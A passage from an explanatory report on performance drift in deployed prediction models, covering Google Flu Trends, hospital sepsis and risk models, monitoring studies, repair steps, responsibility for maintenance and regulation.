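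The likely cause was a concept shift, in which the same amount of flu began to produce more of the searches that the model counted. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have led people to search more about flu.

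The evidence for this is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 terms, so outside researchers used a public Google tool to find similar ones. They found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors.

### Why did nobody correct a visible error sooner?

Alarming news coverage in the 2012–13 season may have contributed to the errors by making healthy people search for flu. But it can't explain errors that began in 2011, and the revised model had already withstood the media panic of 2009. News coverage was still the most popular explanation at the time, and as with the veterans' score, a plausible temporary cause gave people a reason to wait for the problem to go away by itself.

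The choice of measure could also have hidden the problem. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers at Google and the CDC, judged the original and revised models by their correlation with the official figures and by the typical size of their errors. Correlation can't detect this kind of failure because, like the AUROC, it can stay high while the level is badly wrong. If every estimate were exactly twice the official figure, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The size of the errors would have shown the problem if someone had kept checking it every week.

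Most of the information about a flu model's errors arrives in a few winter months, so a team that waits for a complete season before refitting the model can do so about once a year. Outsiders couldn't easily help, because they didn't know the model's search terms. They could compare its estimates with official data. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) did this for 2003 to 2013, but it appeared in October 2013, the month Google announced its changes.

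Google could have corrected the estimates without knowing the cause. Because errors persisted, it could have used recent ones to adjust the next estimate. Suppose the model estimated 4.5% two weeks ago and the official figure was 3%, so the estimate was 1.5 times the official figure. If the model now estimates 6%, dividing by 1.5 gives a corrected estimate of 4%.

A more careful version of this idea worked well when outside researchers tested it. The table gives the average error, in percentage points of doctor visits:

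| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.49 |
| Earlier CDC figures and the time of year | 0.31 |
| Both, with a correction for recent errors | 0.23 |

Old official figures alone were more accurate than Google's model alone, so the model's head start of a week or two had lost much of its value. But combining the two gave the smallest error, so the searches still contained useful information.

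The delay probably also reflects Google's weak incentive to fix the model. Its search business didn't depend on the flu model, and official figures replaced each estimate within two weeks. The engineers who changed the search engine were improving a commercial product, and nothing obliged them to check how their changes affected flu estimates. Google had the data and the ability to correct the model, but no published rule for when to do so.

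### The three cases side by side

The last four rows apply the conditions for catching a failure in time.

| | Breast-screening AI | Veterans' risk score | Google Flu Trends, 2011–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Software on the mammography machines | Fewer hospital stays and deaths, then also the inputs | Probably how people searched, after changes to Google's search engine |
| Type of shift | Covariate shift | Mainly label shift, with other changes in 2020 | Probably concept shift |
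| Earliest useful signal | Software version at once, recall rate within about a week | Outcomes after 90 days | Official figures after one to two weeks |
| Who documented it | Researchers, in a retrospective test | Researchers, about five years later | Journalists and outside researchers |
| Did the signal exist? | Only if the AI had been running | Yes | Yes |
| Would a fixed rule have fired in time? | Yes, after 50 to 100 scans on one machine | Yes for O:E, no for accuracy or AUROC | Yes, probably by March 2012 |
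| Would the alarm have stood out? | Yes | Doubtful, because it would have come during the first pandemic wave | Yes |
| Could someone have acted? | Yes, by returning to human readers, though recalibration takes much longer | Partly, by changing how the VA used the list | Yes, but Google took until October 2013 |

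## What have hospitals that monitor their models found, and who acts on alarms?

Outsiders documented the failures of Google's flu estimates and the veterans' risk score, though they were about five years late with the second. A hospital that monitors its own models ought to do better, but few have published what they found. Those that have describe the drift in far more detail than anyone's response to it.

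### Four models that nobody changed

The fullest account is Kopanitsa's study of four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. One predicts which ward patients will need intensive care within 24 hours, one predicts sepsis, one supports diagnosis in specialist clinics, and one uses CT and MRI scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Staff used all four in routine care for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. Each cell in the table gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

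| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| Scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed most of the sepsis model's deterioration in its first six months. AUROC fell by 0.01, well within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. At that slope, a patient whose forecast odds of sepsis are ten times another patient's has actual odds about seven times as high. By the later period, the slope was 0.69 and the actual ratio was about five. An intercept of −0.41, on the usual definition, means that the odds of sepsis were about a third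 lower than forecast.

The scan model is an exception. Its AUROC fell by 0.07, the most of the four models, but its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. A team that tracked only calibration would have underestimated the problem.

Some of the apparent overestimation may come from staff preventing events that the models had correctly predicted. Consistent with that, the intercept fell about twice as far for the two models that feed alerts or escalation lists as for the two that only display a result. But the first two also had the largest increases in missing inputs, and four systems are too few to separate the explanations. Kopanitsa also excluded any system that staff had retrained or given a new threshold, so these four may have drifted more than models that staff maintain.

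The study didn't test any alarm rule, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate of when one would have fired. The sepsis model's slope for the first six months has a margin of ±0.07. One month holds about a sixth of those data, so a monthly slope would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a three-sigma chart would raise an alarm only if the slope fell below about 0.73. The chance of an alarm would be about 1 in 15 in a month with a true slope of 0.86, and about 2 in 3 in a month at the later average of 0.69. The alarm would therefore most likely have come after the first six months. An AUROC chart would have taken longer, because even at the later average AUROC of 0.75, only about one month in six would cross its limit.

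Sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days to arrive in this organisation, while the slope took months to fall. For a decline this slow, the label delay mattered less than the noise in a month of data. Kopanitsa argues that label delay makes outcome-based monitoring too late and that hospitals should look first to operational signals, an argument that is stronger for a fault that begins suddenly.

### Missing and late inputs

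Kopanitsa also looked at what else changed as calibration got worse. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a value of −0.38 means that when the indicator was one standard deviation higher, the calibration slope was 0.38 standard deviations lower.

| Indicator | Intensive care | Sepsis | Diagnosis | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
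| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Frequency of the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The decline tracked missing inputs in all four systems but did not track demographics in any of them. In the intensive care and sepsis models, the missing values were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and notes that staff hadn't finished. The patients may have been similar to earlier ones, but less information about them was available when the model made its prediction. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out each in turn, the operational signals explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for the population measures.

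These associations may not be causal. Two measures that both worsen steadily for two years will correlate even if they are unconnected, although the pooled analysis adjusts for time. A crowded winter could both delay laboratory results and bring in different patients. The published margins of error also look too narrow. They are mostly around ±0.13, but a simple correlation of −0.4 over 24 months has a margin of about ±0.4. A single author analysed four unnamed systems in one organisation, using records that outsiders can't freely inspect.

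Kopanitsa reports that missing and late inputs rose before or as calibration fell. Without an alarm rule, neither lead time nor a false-alarm rate can be calculated. Still, counting empty fields each day takes almost no effort, and staff can repair a late laboratory feed even if the delay did not affect the model.

### Models that held steady

The two Vanderbilt models described earlier were steadier, with no clear decline among the patients they were first used on. The readmission model came from Ontario, but Davis and colleagues followed a version recalibrated to Vanderbilt's patients, which may help explain its stability. Their count of readmissions also missed patients readmitted to other hospitals. If more patients had started going to other hospitals, the O:E ratio would have fallen even if neither the model nor the care had changed.

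In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023), Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues used control charts to monitor an Amsterdam hospital's model for predicting whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. The model ran in the hospital's record system for a year from October 2021 and scored 3,035 emergency visits. Doctors couldn't see its predictions, so they couldn't change the outcomes by acting on them. The average AUROC was 0.78, and the monthly AUROC, AUPRC and Brier scores all stayed within their control limits.

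The researchers conclude that the tool is robust to a changing environment. During the year, 328 of the visits involved COVID-19, which the training data didn't contain, and the hospital kept relaxing its pandemic rules. But the charts showed only one clear shift in the patient population. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its limits, while the other population measures, including deaths and intensive care admissions, stayed within theirs.

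The charts also had little power to detect a decline. With about 250 visits a month, 34 of them with a positive culture, the monthly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. The values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, as expected from a stable model with so few cases. A three-sigma lower limit would be near 0.63, so if the true AUROC had dropped from 0.78 to 0.70, an alarm would have taken nine or ten months on average.

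The Brier score averaged 0.10, which the researchers take as a sign of good calibration. Predicting the average risk of 13.4% for every patient would have scored 0.116, and 0.10 is too close to that to show that the individual forecasts are right.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts*, the study that found stable AUROCs but some calibration drift, gives a good example of a change that its own summary measures hardly registered. It covers two German hospitals and about 370,000 hospital stays, and the software company Dedalus took part. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a simulation on old records: the researchers trained models on earlier years and ran them on later ones, up to 2021. This is what happened to the sepsis model at one of them, a community hospital:

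| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Alerts rose by 45% in three years, although sepsis was no more common at the end than at the start. Even if the model had flagged every sepsis case, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from 14% to under 10%. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic. The researchers suspect that longer patient records caused it. But records also got longer at the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, and its sepsis alert rate stayed near 13%.

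They nevertheless found no significant change in the model's usefulness, because they measured it by net benefit. This measure counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, which get a smaller weight that depends on the alert threshold. The sepsis threshold was about 2.7%, so it takes 36 false alerts to cancel one correct one. Five more false alerts per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit only as much as losing 0.14 correct ones. That trade-off may be reasonable for finding sepsis, but a nurse who has to answer the alerts would notice the extra ones, as the nurses in Michigan did.

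### A rehearsal at two British hospital trusts

A small hospital could learn more by comparing its charts with those of other hospitals, but privacy rules make it hard to pool patients' records. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own data and shares only summaries. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two NHS trusts with two commercial AIs that read chest X-rays. They simulated monitoring by running 898 old X-rays through the system at one trust and 564 at the other, and nobody used the results in patient care. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.

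The system worked technically, showing results on a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image entered. The study had no true labels, so it is harder to judge what the system detected. The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and most of those had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same 898 images, so the monitor would have flagged nearly one in ten whatever their quality.

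They also ran two CUSUM charts for each of the 40 findings the AI can report, such as an enlarged aorta, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report that finding, adjusted for age and sex. Four charts raised an alarm. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, so the 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average.

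A third monitor tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's answers. At one trust the rate didn't change. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the tenth, although no single reader crossed a control limit. The rise could mean that readers were relying too heavily on the AI or that they had learned when to trust it, and telling these apart would require true labels.

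The platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they lost everything from that trust's input and output monitors. A hospital that found a problem after two months would have had no record of how it began.

### From an alarm to a decision

None of these studies follows an alarm through to a decision and then checks whether the decision helped. Two examples from live use come closest. In the London breast-screening project, the team changed the AI's thresholds after two weeks because it was recalling too many women, and Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues only simulated retraining after an alarm.

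There is more advice than evidence. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of a working group convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. They would first establish whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally ask whether anyone has changed how cases are labelled. A check of the data feed can reasonably come before all of this, because it takes hours and needs no outcomes. Putting the cheap and reversible steps first gives this order:

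1. Check the data feed for missing, late or altered inputs.
2. Label a sample of recent cases.
3. Adjust the alert threshold.
4. Recalibrate the forecasts.
5. Retrain the model.

A hospital can switch the model off at any point, and may have to do so before anything else if the alarm is sudden and the possible harm is serious.

One reason to check the data feed first is that repairing the model can hide a fault in the data. Suppose 10% of patients have some complication, and a broken feed leaves out a blood test the model uses, so its average forecast falls to 6%. Recalibration would raise the average back to 10%, and every chart would look normal. When someone fixed the feed a month later, the recalibrated model would predict about 16% on average.

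If the feed is sound and the labelled sample confirms a decline, the right repair depends on what has gone wrong. In the invented clinic, 500 patients were scored at 20% risk, but their true risk had doubled to 40%. The clinic treats anyone above 30%, so it was treating none of them. Lowering the threshold to 15% would get all 500 treated the same day, but doctors would still see 20% on the screen. Recalibration would raise the forecasts to 40%, so the same patients would be treated without changing the threshold. The displayed number matters if doctors use it to weigh up a risky treatment or to advise a patient.

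Neither repair improves how the model ranks patients. On the invented ward, fever was the model's only input and had stopped predicting sepsis, so no threshold would have worked and retraining wouldn't have helped. The ward would have had to find other inputs or switch the model off.

Recalibration also needs less data than retraining. About 100 events are enough to estimate the O:E ratio to within 20%, which at a sepsis rate of 7% means outcomes for roughly 1,400 patients. Davis and colleagues point out that retraining from recent cases discards what the old model had learned, can fit the new data too closely, and may do no better than recalibration. Retraining can also build the effects of treatment into the model. Statistical procedures for choosing among the options test whether an update brings a significant improvement, but the updated model may still not be good enough to use.

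Sometimes a hospital shouldn't recalibrate its model. Vanderbilt uses its readmission forecasts as a benchmark for quality of care. If each hospital recalibrated such a model to its own patients, every hospital's ratio of observed to expected readmissions would return to 1, and the benchmark would no longer show differences in quality between hospitals. Davis and colleagues therefore want benchmark models maintained regionally or nationally, and models that guide individual treatment maintained locally.

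Rotalinti and colleagues would decide in advance how fast to act, by setting a warning threshold that prompts an investigation and a higher one that prompts action. The thresholds could be based on the AUROC, calibration, or the number of patients whose treatment would change. The last is probably the easiest for clinicians to judge, and in the invented clinic, treatment would change for half of all patients. A sudden, large change in a model that diagnoses or triages patients may justify suspending it at once, while closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a small, slow change in a screening tool.

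In their examples, a gradual drift might take five to ten years and an abrupt one days or weeks. Kopanitsa's models lost much of their calibration within months, which falls between the two, so a hospital that sorted its alarms by speed alone wouldn't know how to classify that loss.

Staff also need to know what has happened to the model. Davis and colleagues cite a US surgical risk calculator that displays a banner after each update, so that surgeons aren't surprised when a familiar kind of patient gets a different risk estimate. Users should also report problems, because they may notice a failing model before any monitor does.

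### Whose job is it?

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare, 19 of them in the United States. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage a hospital's information systems and data, and the rest were doctors, computer scientists and specialists in law or ethics. Nearly all knew that models get worse with time, and most could describe a case. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals that build their own AI.

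The chief medical informatics officer of one large academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored none of its models about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each one once a year. If a model fails at a random time, a yearly check finds the failure six months later on average. An informaticist elsewhere said their institution compares a tool's performance with the published figures at some later point. A third person described a more active system, in which the team sets limits on how far predictions can drift and tries retraining a model when it exceeds them. Predictions "always do" drift, this person said, partly because of weekly and seasonal patterns. Limits that ignore these patterns will trigger a lot of unnecessary retraining.

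One computer scientist had worked in a hospital IT department where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Any model that used those results would have based its predictions on wrong data. Comparing each test's results before and after every change to the system might have exposed the fault within days.

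When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor models, people tended to name somebody else. A machine learning researcher felt that a deployed model was no longer a researcher's job and suggested the IT department, but said its staff were already overwhelmed by old software. Another computer scientist also said IT departments are too busy "keeping the lights on" to recalibrate models. The remaining option is the doctors and nurses who use the model, but a legal expert compared relying on them to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper.

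An individual clinician also sees too few cases to notice that a tool works badly for a small group of patients. One nurse may see an odd result this month and another nurse may see a second one next spring, and neither has reason to suspect a pattern. When a hospital does train people to look for such patterns, they tend to leave for better-paid jobs and take their knowledge of the models with them.

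Owens and colleagues also argue that the gap is partly deliberate. Hospitals don't want to fall behind in adopting AI, and they aren't always liable for harm they didn't know about, so ignorance can benefit them. The interviews support the claim about falling behind well, since several people described that fear. The claim that hospitals benefit from ignorance rests more on sociological theory than on anything a hospital executive admitted, and a shortage of money and staff would produce much the same neglect. The sample is also small, and the researchers found many participants through personal contacts and referrals.

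The most practical proposal in the interviews came from an informaticist who wanted AI models to be governed like hospital laboratory tests. Under US rules, a hospital laboratory has to check an approved test locally before relying on it, and has to appoint a director who is responsible for the laboratory's testing. The director can delegate the work, but inspectors still know who is responsible. Another participant wanted something like a car's service manual, with fixed checks every three months, which would cut the average wait between a problem arising and the next check from six months to about six weeks.

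### What regulators ask for

Regulators put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that a company selling AI as a medical device has to show that the device performs as intended throughout its life. Regulators generally audit whether the company monitors the device, rather than monitoring it themselves. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the MHRA jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which covers monitoring deployed models and managing the risks of retraining.

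The FDA also encourages predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes in advance how it may modify a model, how it will test each modification, and how it will reverse an update that makes things worse. These plans suit foreseeable repairs, such as a new threshold after a scanner upgrade, but they can't list repairs for changes that nobody expected.

Practice lags well behind these expectations. In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. Some of the others may have had monitoring that their documents didn't mention, and a written plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. The FDA also has limited authority over AI that doesn't count as a medical device, and Owens and colleagues say that much of the AI hospitals use falls into this category.

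The FDA has begun to look for better methods. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US non-profit organisation, said that it had won an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices to reports about AI, and has received the first ones. Such a network depends on somebody noticing a problem, so it is better suited to catching a flood of alerts than a drop in calibration slope from 0.99 to 0.86.

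The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market, but the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the 2028 date is a year later than originally planned.

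The EU made the change through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The ordinary rules for medical devices still apply, and manufacturers will eventually have to satisfy the AI rules as well.

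Even when the manufacturer is responsible, the hospital holds most of the evidence. A manufacturer might see a fault that affects all its customers, but unless a hospital sends it data, it can't see that the hospital's laboratory results have begun to arrive late, or that fewer of the hospital's flagged patients turn out to have sepsis. The hospital may see the decline but be unable to fix the model. Davis and colleagues warn that licences can forbid a customer to recalibrate or retrain a commercial model, and that manufacturers often document their training methods too poorly for anyone else to try. The hospital can then report the problem, wait for an update, or switch the model off.

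Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they buy a tool. Health Data Management divides it into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. The third is easy to forget and needs the most evidence, because somebody has to show on new cases that the repair worked.
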